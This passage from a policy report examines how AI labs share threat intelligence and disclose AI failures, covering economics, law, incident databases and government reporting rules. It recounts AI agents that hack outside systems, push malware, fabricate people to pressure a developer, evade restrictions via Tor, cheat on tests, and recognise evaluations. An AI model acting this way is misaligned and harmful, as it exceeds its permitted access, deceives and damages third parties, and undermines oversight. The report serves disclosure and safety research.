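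Accounts are as easy to replace as many internet addresses. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A shared list of account names would therefore soon be out of date. Payment details may stay useful longer. Labs could also make new accounts harder to open by verifying identities more strictly, though this would inconvenience other users. Descriptions of how attackers operate should stay useful longest, as they do for conventional attacks.

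False positives are likely because legitimate researchers often do what attackers do. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it believed was the first ransomware to use an AI model. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded to VirusTotal while testing it. The attackers in Anthropic's espionage case exploited this resemblance by posing as security testers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to extract a model's abilities through distillation and warns that each also has benign uses.

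A mistake in a shared list could also do more harm than a mistake by one company. A researcher wrongly banned by one company can move to a competitor, but if six companies acted automatically on the same list, the researcher would lose access to most of the leading American models at once.

These problems could be smaller in the AI exchange because it has few members. Six members form only 15 pairs, so each could compare its data with every other's, whereas a company choosing among threat feeds faces dozens of providers that keep their methods secret. The members could also agree on common definitions more easily than the producers of STIX data did.

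The labs also have the advantage of seeing whole conversations. A firewall log shows that a machine tried a password, but a conversation may show what the user wanted, whom they planned to target and whether the model helped. This should help labs distinguish researchers from criminals and provide the context that recipients of threat feeds often lacked. The advantage shrinks when attackers lie about who they are, split a task into harmless pieces or mix their requests with other people's. Anthropic reported all three tactics.

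A company that receives a reported jailbreak can also run it on its own model and see within minutes whether it works. Recipients can rarely confirm for themselves a report about an internet address or a banned account, so false positives should be a much smaller problem for jailbreaks than for reports about people.

### Models that no provider can watch

The exchange can cover only misuse that somebody can observe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most advanced models on computers they control or supervise, so they can look for misuse and close accounts. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer never sees the prompts given to a downloaded model and has no account to ban. Just Security adds that users can cheaply retrain such a model to stop it refusing harmful requests.

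Some users of open-weight models are still visible to a provider. PROMPTSTEAL, a program in Google's 2025 report, generated its commands with Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reached the model through Hugging Face, which hosts models for others, so at least one provider handled the requests. (Ukraine's computer emergency team had already described the program as LAMEHUG.) Many users have a reason to rent access in this way because large models need expensive hardware. But most hosting companies are outside the Forum, and a smaller model is sometimes enough. PromptLock, for example, used an open-weight OpenAI model that ran on the local machine.

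New capabilities also spread beyond monitored services sooner than they used to. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months in 2025, and by four to seven months by mid-2026. Meserole warned that distillation makes this worse when the copied models are openly released, because attackers of all kinds can then use them without safeguards.

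This limits how much misuse an exchange can cover. Suppose 30 per cent of AI-assisted fraud uses models that nobody monitors, and the labs detect 40 per cent of the rest. Even if they shared every case they detected, the exchange would contain only 28 per cent of the total. The real figures are unknown, and there is no equivalent of the network telescope for estimating them. Evidence of misuse involving unmonitored models has to come from the victims' side, in phishing emails and malicious programs, and it often won't show which model the attacker used.

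### Do rivals have a reason to contribute?

When the US government was encouraging firms to form ISACs, the economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled firms that benefit both from their own security spending and from the information other firms share (*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, 2003). They found that sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security at a lower cost, but that without further incentives each will try to use the others' information and withhold its own.

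In a simple example, two labs each need the equivalent of 30 analysts to keep misuse at an acceptable level, and each can use half of what the other finds and shares.

- If both share, each needs only 20 analysts, because it gets the benefit of ten more from the other.
- If Lab A withholds its findings while Lab B shares, B needs all 30 analysts. A benefits from half of B's work and needs only 15.
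- If both withhold, each needs 30.

Labs A and B each do best by withholding while the other shares, but if both withhold, they end up paying for 60 analysts instead of 40. Companies can avoid this outcome if they deal with one another repeatedly and can see who contributes. That is easier among the Forum's six members than among the hundreds in Automated Indicator Sharing, although the Forum has not described any rule that requires members to contribute.

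Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more optimistic result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, two competitors decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Better security makes customers more willing to buy and eases the pressure to cut prices. Sharing and investment therefore reinforce each other, whereas Gordon and colleagues had found that firms spend less once they share. The gains are larger when the firms are big and when their products are close substitutes. Both conditions seem to hold for the leading AI labs.

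However, the optimistic result depends on customers rewarding better security, and the victims of AI misuse are often not the lab's customers. Someone who loses money to a fraudster using a chatbot may never have used that chatbot. The lab may suffer bad publicity, but it bears little of the loss, so it has less reason to pay for prevention than the firms in either model.

In distillation, unlike other misuse, the lab itself is the victim. This may explain why three competitors cooperated on it, and it suggests that their cooperation is a poor guide to how much they will share about fraud or propaganda.

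### Competition and privacy law

The US competition authorities published general guidelines on cooperation between rivals in 2000 and withdrew them in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers cyberattacks, but according to a bill summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), no equivalent protection exists for AI threats.

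Two senators and two members of the House introduced the proposal in July 2026. It would give companies a defence against antitrust claims. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a company would have to prove that it shared information in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The listed risks include distillation by hostile states, help with weapons or hacking, and loss of control over AI. Ordinary fraud and influence campaigns are not on the list, so the bill would probably not cover the Russian and Iranian cases. The bill also would not permit boycotts, so six companies that all refused the same customer because of a list they shared might still face a lawsuit.

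The bill would also protect agreements to delay new models, which is far more controversial. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broad exemption of this kind. Most of the competition experts asked about coordinated delays in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Neither response was about threat sharing, but because the bill covers both, opposition to coordinated delays could hold up protection for threat sharing too.

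It is hard to tell how much of the labs' caution is due to the law. A Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, but it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. It also presumes that existing law allows some sharing. The Forum's members exchanged jailbreaks without a new law, which suggests that legal uncertainty limits and slows sharing more than it prevents it.

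Privacy law is a separate obstacle, and the bill would change only antitrust law. Under European data protection rules, an email address or payment detail is personal data, and a hash of it can be too if somebody can link it back to the person. Fraud prevention can justify using such data, but a company still has to show that sharing is necessary and weigh it against the person's interests. Sharing whole conversations is harder to justify, since they may contain health information, business secrets or the names of people who did nothing wrong. A lab can avoid much of this difficulty by describing the method of misuse or rewriting the prompts without personal details, but other labs then have less to match against their own accounts.

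## How AI failures have been recorded and disclosed

Unlike a misuse report, a failure report often describes what the developer's own product did, so publishing it can embarrass the developer or expose it to lawsuits. Public databases have collected accounts of AI failures since 2020, but they depend mainly on what developers, victims and journalists make public. In four cases from the summer of 2026, the first public account appeared eight to about 100 days after the failure.

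### Three collections and a common form

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, opened the AI Incident Database in 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The database lists incidents, which are events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a link to a published account, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. Each entry gives a date, a short description, the alleged developer and user of the system, and the people allegedly harmed.

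The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to scan news articles, pick out those about harm from AI and group articles about the same event. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so.

AI Incident Sharing, which MITRE opened in October 2024, is more like the closed exchanges used in cybersecurity. Organisations submit accounts of attacks or accidents involving AI systems, and MITRE passes anonymised versions to trusted members. The scheme could collect cases that never reach the press, if organisations submit them.

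In February 2025, the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 fields, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The framework draws partly on the fields of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor, so entries from either should be fairly easy to convert. Only seven of the fields are compulsory, and producers of STIX data left most optional fields empty.

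Even people who use the same reporting form can disagree about what to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes applied to them, and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. A case from July 2026 shows why. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally stop models from helping with attacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure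 the project's maintainer into accepting it.

UK AISI found no resulting harm, so an editor using the OECD's terms might call this case a hazard, while the AI Incident Database would count it as a near miss. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so one database could reasonably list a single incident and another ten or 19. Two databases could therefore have few matching entries even if they covered the same events.

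### How long the 2026 disclosures took

The databases' coverage is unknown because AI failures have no equivalent of the network telescope. A database built on public accounts can't list a case before somebody publishes it, so its delay is at least the time to publication. The table counts the days from the start of each event.

| Case | Event | Detected | Affected party told | First published | Delay to publication |
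|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI agent breaches Hugging Face | 8–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Found it first | 16 July | 8 days |
| Claude sends false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Within about two months | After about two months | 9 October | 70–100 days |
| Agents attack outsiders in UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August | 4 August | 10 days |
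| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Various dates | Various dates | By 16 October | Varies |

The Medicare case is the best documented because emails and text messages about it were tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement two weeks later.

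Up to 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. It sent the email about 29 days later, and the public heard 14 days after that. Even if OpenAI had written to the agency on the day it recorded the breach, the warning could have come nearly eight weeks late.

The recipient also lost time. OpenAI had sent its message to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The message accurately described a "security vulnerability", but that wording probably encouraged staff to treat it as just another software flaw to check. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

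Hugging Face discovered its own breach, an attack by an OpenAI agent that peaked between 11 and 13 July, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected, and claimed responsibility on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI had noticed the attack only well after the threat was contained (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). The first account was also incomplete. By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agent got into accounts at four other services, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported.

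UK AISI was quicker, but partly by luck. General security monitoring raised the alarm because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. Nothing was monitoring the test itself. The activity had begun three days before the alert, after which the team stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, a student in Texas had warned the maintainer that the proposed code contained malware, and the agent had used a fake account to try to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

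The Philadelphia case did little damage but took much longer to surface. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In one case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

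OpenAI published most of its cases in batches. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reported that the company released six on 16 September, along with a voluntary framework for such disclosures. Another disclosure followed ten days later, covered by ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The 19 may include the two OpenAI cases in the table. Any failure from May or June in the 16 September batch was at least 78 days old when it was disclosed.

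These delays are longer than the one to three days that most scanning feeds took, and closer to the two months between Anthropic discovering the espionage campaign and reporting it. But four dated cases are far too few to establish a typical delay, and they are the ones that attracted enough attention for somebody to work out the dates.

### Why nobody knows how many were missed

The number of published cases equals the number of failures multiplied by the share detected and the share of detected failures that are published. OpenAI's 19 published cases are therefore equally consistent with very different totals. If the company detected 90 per cent of its agents' failures and published 90 per cent of those, there were about 23 failures. If it detected half and published half of those, there were 76. If it detected a tenth and published half of those, there were 380.

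Most of OpenAI's cases come from May and June, but that doesn't mean its agents misbehaved most in those months. OpenAI says it discovered the Australian incidents after the Hugging Face breach, when it had begun to search its old records. A count of incidents by month may therefore mainly show which months' records someone searched.

A large search that finds few failures does not necessarily show that failures are rare. Anthropic first reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search. Most of those 481 million transcripts may have given the model no chance to reach the internet. A search also finds only the kinds of behaviour it was set up to recognise. Anthropic's *Improving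 our alignment and security efforts* describes looking for models that had broken out of their test environments and for environments that were wrongly configured. A false police tip submitted through an ordinary web form would not have fit either category.

Researchers can estimate how many failures a search misses. In a study of cheating during its evaluations, UK AISI had an AI monitor read the records of each run, and tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already found by hand. If a monitor detects 40 of 50 such cases, it probably misses about a fifth of all cases, and the researchers can adjust their total. They still described their results as lower bounds, which is sensible because the cases people notice are likely to be the easier ones. Developers could also run two different monitors over the same records and apply the capture-recapture method to the results. This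 would not detect failures that both monitors miss, or reveal failures that a company finds and keeps to itself.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. All the cases in the table involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the security company Gray Swan's own safety tests, published in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), suggest that this is weak evidence of whose models behave worst. In tests of AI agents across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate reported, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating on a test is milder than breaking into a government portal, and OpenAI's incidents involved earlier models. Even so, ranking developers by their published incidents would penalise those that search hardest and publish most.

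### What a replay can establish

Researchers can sometimes rerun an AI failure, which is rarely possible with a conventional cyberattack. In its August report, UK AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent concluded in one of its notes, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, that "GitHub is genuinely real", but then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

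Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this by restarting the agent shortly before it submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to insert as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue while another program made up the replies from GitHub and other services, so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

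After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sampled run, even with all 16 edits. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added as well, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The replay is more useful to another developer than the original incident report. It makes it unlikely that the agent was confused and that clearer information about its surroundings would solve the problem, as someone who had read only the August account might reasonably have concluded. It also shows that questioning a model about its judgement is a poor test of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

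Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but the researchers could not confirm the cause because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model.

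Anthropic found a similar result in one of its own incidents. When it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis.

Replays have two main weaknesses. First, the model may detect that the replies it receives are fabricated. The output of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, described the replies as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs of a related test, so the researchers left it out of the replay. Second, a replay requires privileged access. UK AISI had the full transcript, the model's unabridged reasoning and permission to switch off its filters. Even within UK AISI and Anthropic, only a few researchers could read the unredacted transcripts. The work also took time, and the results came out on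 23 October, 80 days after the first report.

### Does one model's failure predict another's?

The same researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. Each challenge gave the agent a permitted target and described earlier attempts that had failed. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
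|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

If the figures are taken at face value, the report on Mythos 5 went out of date with the next version, when the rate fell from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Lists of malicious addresses go out of date in much the same way. OpenAI's figures, however, rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, so a recipient reassured by the earlier result would have been badly unprepared for the later model.

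Both trends are less clear than they appear. The later Anthropic models more often mentioned that they might be in a test of their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-5.5's zero is also doubtful, because when that model gave up on an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty in getting an account, and seldom cited the harm. It might therefore attack where there are fewer such obstacles.

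The developer's name is also a poor predictor of how often a model cheats. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, about 55 percentage points below Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same company. That gap is larger than the one between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. A report that one model cheats is therefore weak evidence of how often another will.

A failure recorded in one model can still be a good guide to what to look for in others, because the kind of failure seems to transfer between models much better than its frequency. In UK AISI's test, six of the eight models, including some from each of the two developers, attempted the same kind of attack at least sometimes. Even a low rate can matter at scale, since a model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs will do so about 800 times in 100,000.

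A narrative of what Mythos 5 did in July will lose much of its value as developers replace the model. The 100 scenarios will be worth exchanging for longer, because any developer can run them on its next model and measure that model's failure rate, as it can with a reported jailbreak. But models may learn to recognise a scenario that circulates widely, and a good score would then mean very little.

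### Who holds the evidence

The victim of an AI failure usually sees only its effects. Services Australia apparently learned from OpenAI's email that somebody had been inside its portal, and the police website had no reason to treat one false tip differently from other spam. Even Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself, disclosed it five days before OpenAI claimed responsibility. The developer has the transcript, the model's reasoning and the exact version, and often nobody else can connect the event to a particular AI system. OpenAI and Volexity had a similar split of information when they saw the phishing operation from opposite sides, but in an AI failure the developer is responsible for the damage.

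Unless a law requires a report, the developer also decides whether to make one. The clearest example concerns OpenAI agents that used a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers later found the activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the site from sources connected with OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, which is reasonable but rests on the timing of the visits. If the inference is correct, the company knew about the agents for weeks or months and said nothing until others published the story.

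OpenAI has said publicly that the industry lacks rules for such cases. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it is "past time for us to define standards". OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September and sets out which examples the company will report and what each report will include. This is better than having no policy, and OpenAI has since published more cases than any other developer mentioned here. But the company wrote the criteria, applies them to evidence that only it can see, and can change them.

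Developers have legitimate reasons to wait. An early report may be wrong, and publishing the flaw in the Medicare portal before Services Australia had fixed it would have helped other attackers. These reasons justify delaying the public announcement, but they do not explain why OpenAI took about four weeks to send a private email after its security team recorded the breach.

AI developers have less incentive to report failures than members of Automated Indicator Sharing had to contribute. Those members gained nothing by contributing, but it didn't count against them. A developer that reports a failure pays for the investigation and is then criticized, while its competitors get the warning for free. Its strongest motive to report may be the fear that someone else will do so first.

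Outside evaluators weaken the developer's control a little. UK AISI had its own evidence because it ran the models itself, and it published within a week of detection even though its test design had contributed to the incident. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as UK AISI, that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, so at least two organisations have checked the same evidence. But evaluators can check only the models and tests they are given, and UK AISI could switch off the filters only because the developers trusted it to. No outside evaluator was watching when the Medicare breach happened inside OpenAI.

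## What governments have set up to receive AI incident reports

The European Union and California require developers of the most powerful models to report some serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US federal government has relied on voluntary schemes, which deal mainly with cyberattacks and software flaws. None of these arrangements requires anyone to pass individual failure reports to other developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

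### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), working with two other government offices, to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Its purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, was to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure.

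Six months later, on 3 February 2026, the centre was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he knew of no launch date. Officials were considering several options and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did among themselves.

There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened. A September client alert from the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), surveys new federal, state and private schemes but does not mention the centre.

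CISA set up an earlier channel in January 2025, when it published a playbook of voluntary procedures for exchanging information about AI-related cyber threats with companies and foreign partners (CISA, 2025).

### Is a new centre necessary?

The IT-ISAC, the existing centre for information technology companies, argued that AI does not need a separate centre. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate centre for phishing or customised malware. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, know their own sectors and exchange information through a national council. If the government has intelligence about AI-driven attacks, it can already share it with them.

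The case for a new centre is that many sectors use the same AI systems. If a hidden instruction in a document can take over a popular AI assistant, a hospital and a bank that both use it have the same problem. But they belong to different ISACs, and the company that can fix the problem may belong to neither. An AI-ISAC would put the developer in the same group as its customers. Andersen also worried that if the government designed the centre badly, the industry might later create "a separate, parallel group".

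The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is convincing for attacks that AI merely assists. A bank can block a phishing email written by a chatbot the same way it blocks any other phishing email. The argument is weaker for flaws in the models themselves, because a bank's security team can't retrain a model.

Neither proposal clearly covers AI failures. The term "AI-security threat information" fits attacks that target or use a model, but it fits poorly when a model deletes a customer's records on its own.

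### Gold Eagle and software flaws

While the AI-ISAC remained under discussion, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a narrower body, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with AI developers and operators of essential services. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, its functions are to coordinate who scans which software, find and validate flaws, and set priorities for distributing the fixes.

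Suppose an AI lab's model finds a flaw in software that many power companies use, and a bank's model finds the same flaw a day later. Without coordination, the software's maker gets two differently worded reports and has to work out whether they describe the same flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to test the flaw, merge the reports and send the result to the maker through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Fixes for serious flaws go ahead of less urgent ones.

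Gold Eagle should avoid some of the problems of threat feeds, because an engineer can test a reported software flaw, as a lab can test a jailbreak, and the report stays valid until someone fixes the flaw. But there may be more reports than people can handle. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization" of the flaws that AI systems find.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, expects the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to fail. Its *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) cites the poor record of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) and argues that government clearinghouses do not deliver timely information that people can act on. The comparison is fair on incentives, since companies join both programs voluntarily. It is less persuasive on quality, because AIS distributed millions of unverified addresses, while Gold Eagle's purpose is to verify.

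The terms of participation were vague at first. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not say which AI developers were involved. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) said it was unclear how companies would join or how the government would protect sensitive information about flaws.

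For AI incidents, the more important limit is that Gold Eagle does not take incident reports. According to the Wiley alert, flaws found by AI go to Gold Eagle, while active incidents go through older channels. If an AI agent broke into a government portal, Gold Eagle could handle the flaw in the portal but not the question of why the agent exploited it.

### A council and an accord

DHS also created a forum for officials and companies to discuss threats, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which it announced in a federal notice on 1 July 2026. The forum replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. DHS abolished that council in 2025, and many operators of water, power and telephone networks felt abandoned.

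The notice provides for four kinds of council, covering designated infrastructure sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. CISA appoints the members. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, the notice also exempts the councils from the federal law that opens advisory committees to the public. Companies can therefore describe incidents without journalists present.

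But the notice does not protect the company from every other participant. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the notice omits the old council's liability protections, which had let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may provide some of that protection if the company is sharing a cyber threat indicator, but a frank account of what went wrong in its own AI system may not qualify as one.

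ANCHOR-CI gives collective advice to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It could discuss AI failures, but it was not designed to collect and distribute reports of them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the two-page text, the companies are asked to prevent their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the accord: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board.

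Under the accord, a report of a failure would go from engineers to the checking team, the auditor and the board. The companies would not have to send it to the government, the victim or another developer. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and could decide at those meetings to exchange incident reports, but the published description does not require this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

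### What developers must report by law

The compulsory reporting rules are laws in the EU, California and New York. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

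| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model of its developer | Largely the same as California |
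| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What other developers see | No duty to pass reports on | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report |
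| In force? | Since August 2025, with later dates for older models | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

(Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it is bound by the Act's general duty to report but not by these deadlines. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

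The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules for software like this from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

California sets a much higher threshold for reporting than the EU. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report the deception only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

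The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent broke into somebody else's system instead of deceiving OpenAI. New York's similar definition would probably not have covered it either. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the agent was internal and the breach happened in Australia, so it is uncertain whether European rules would have applied.

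If one of these laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach sooner, but to officials in California, New York or the EU rather than to the agency whose portal had the flaw. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before the email. The deadlines also run only from when the developer discovers the incident, so they could not have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded it.

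### Reporting to an authority and sharing with peers

An authority needs an incident report to decide whether the public is in danger and whether the company broke the law, while a competing developer wants to know whether its own model would behave the same way as the one in the report.

Suppose an agent at Lab A disables the software that records its actions, and the lab concludes that this meets California's definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 requires the lab to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Lab A could fit this on one page. To test its own agents for the same failure, Lab B would need the task, the tools the agent had and the point at which it went wrong. Lab A might need weeks to prepare that material in a form that others can run.

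Lab B would not receive the page either. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. If Lab A reported a case in early January, other developers might first see any sign of it almost a year later, in a summary that combined it with other cases and left out the details needed to reproduce it. Lab A would probably have replaced the model by then.

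Confidential reporting to an authority still has advantages over exchange between rivals. A company can include trade secrets that it would never send to a competitor, and California exempts the reports from public records requests. The authority also sees reports from several developers, so it could notice that three of them had the same problem even if none knew about the others. It would need staff who can recognise the pattern and permission to warn the other developers. California's law allows the emergency office to forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list developers as recipients.

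### Does the 2015 Act cover a failure with no attacker?

A developer that wants to warn its peers directly needs to know whether US law protects the warning. The 2015 Act protects the sharing of a "cyber threat indicator", which it defines as information necessary to describe or identify any of several listed items, including a security vulnerability and "a method of defeating a security control or exploitation of a security vulnerability".

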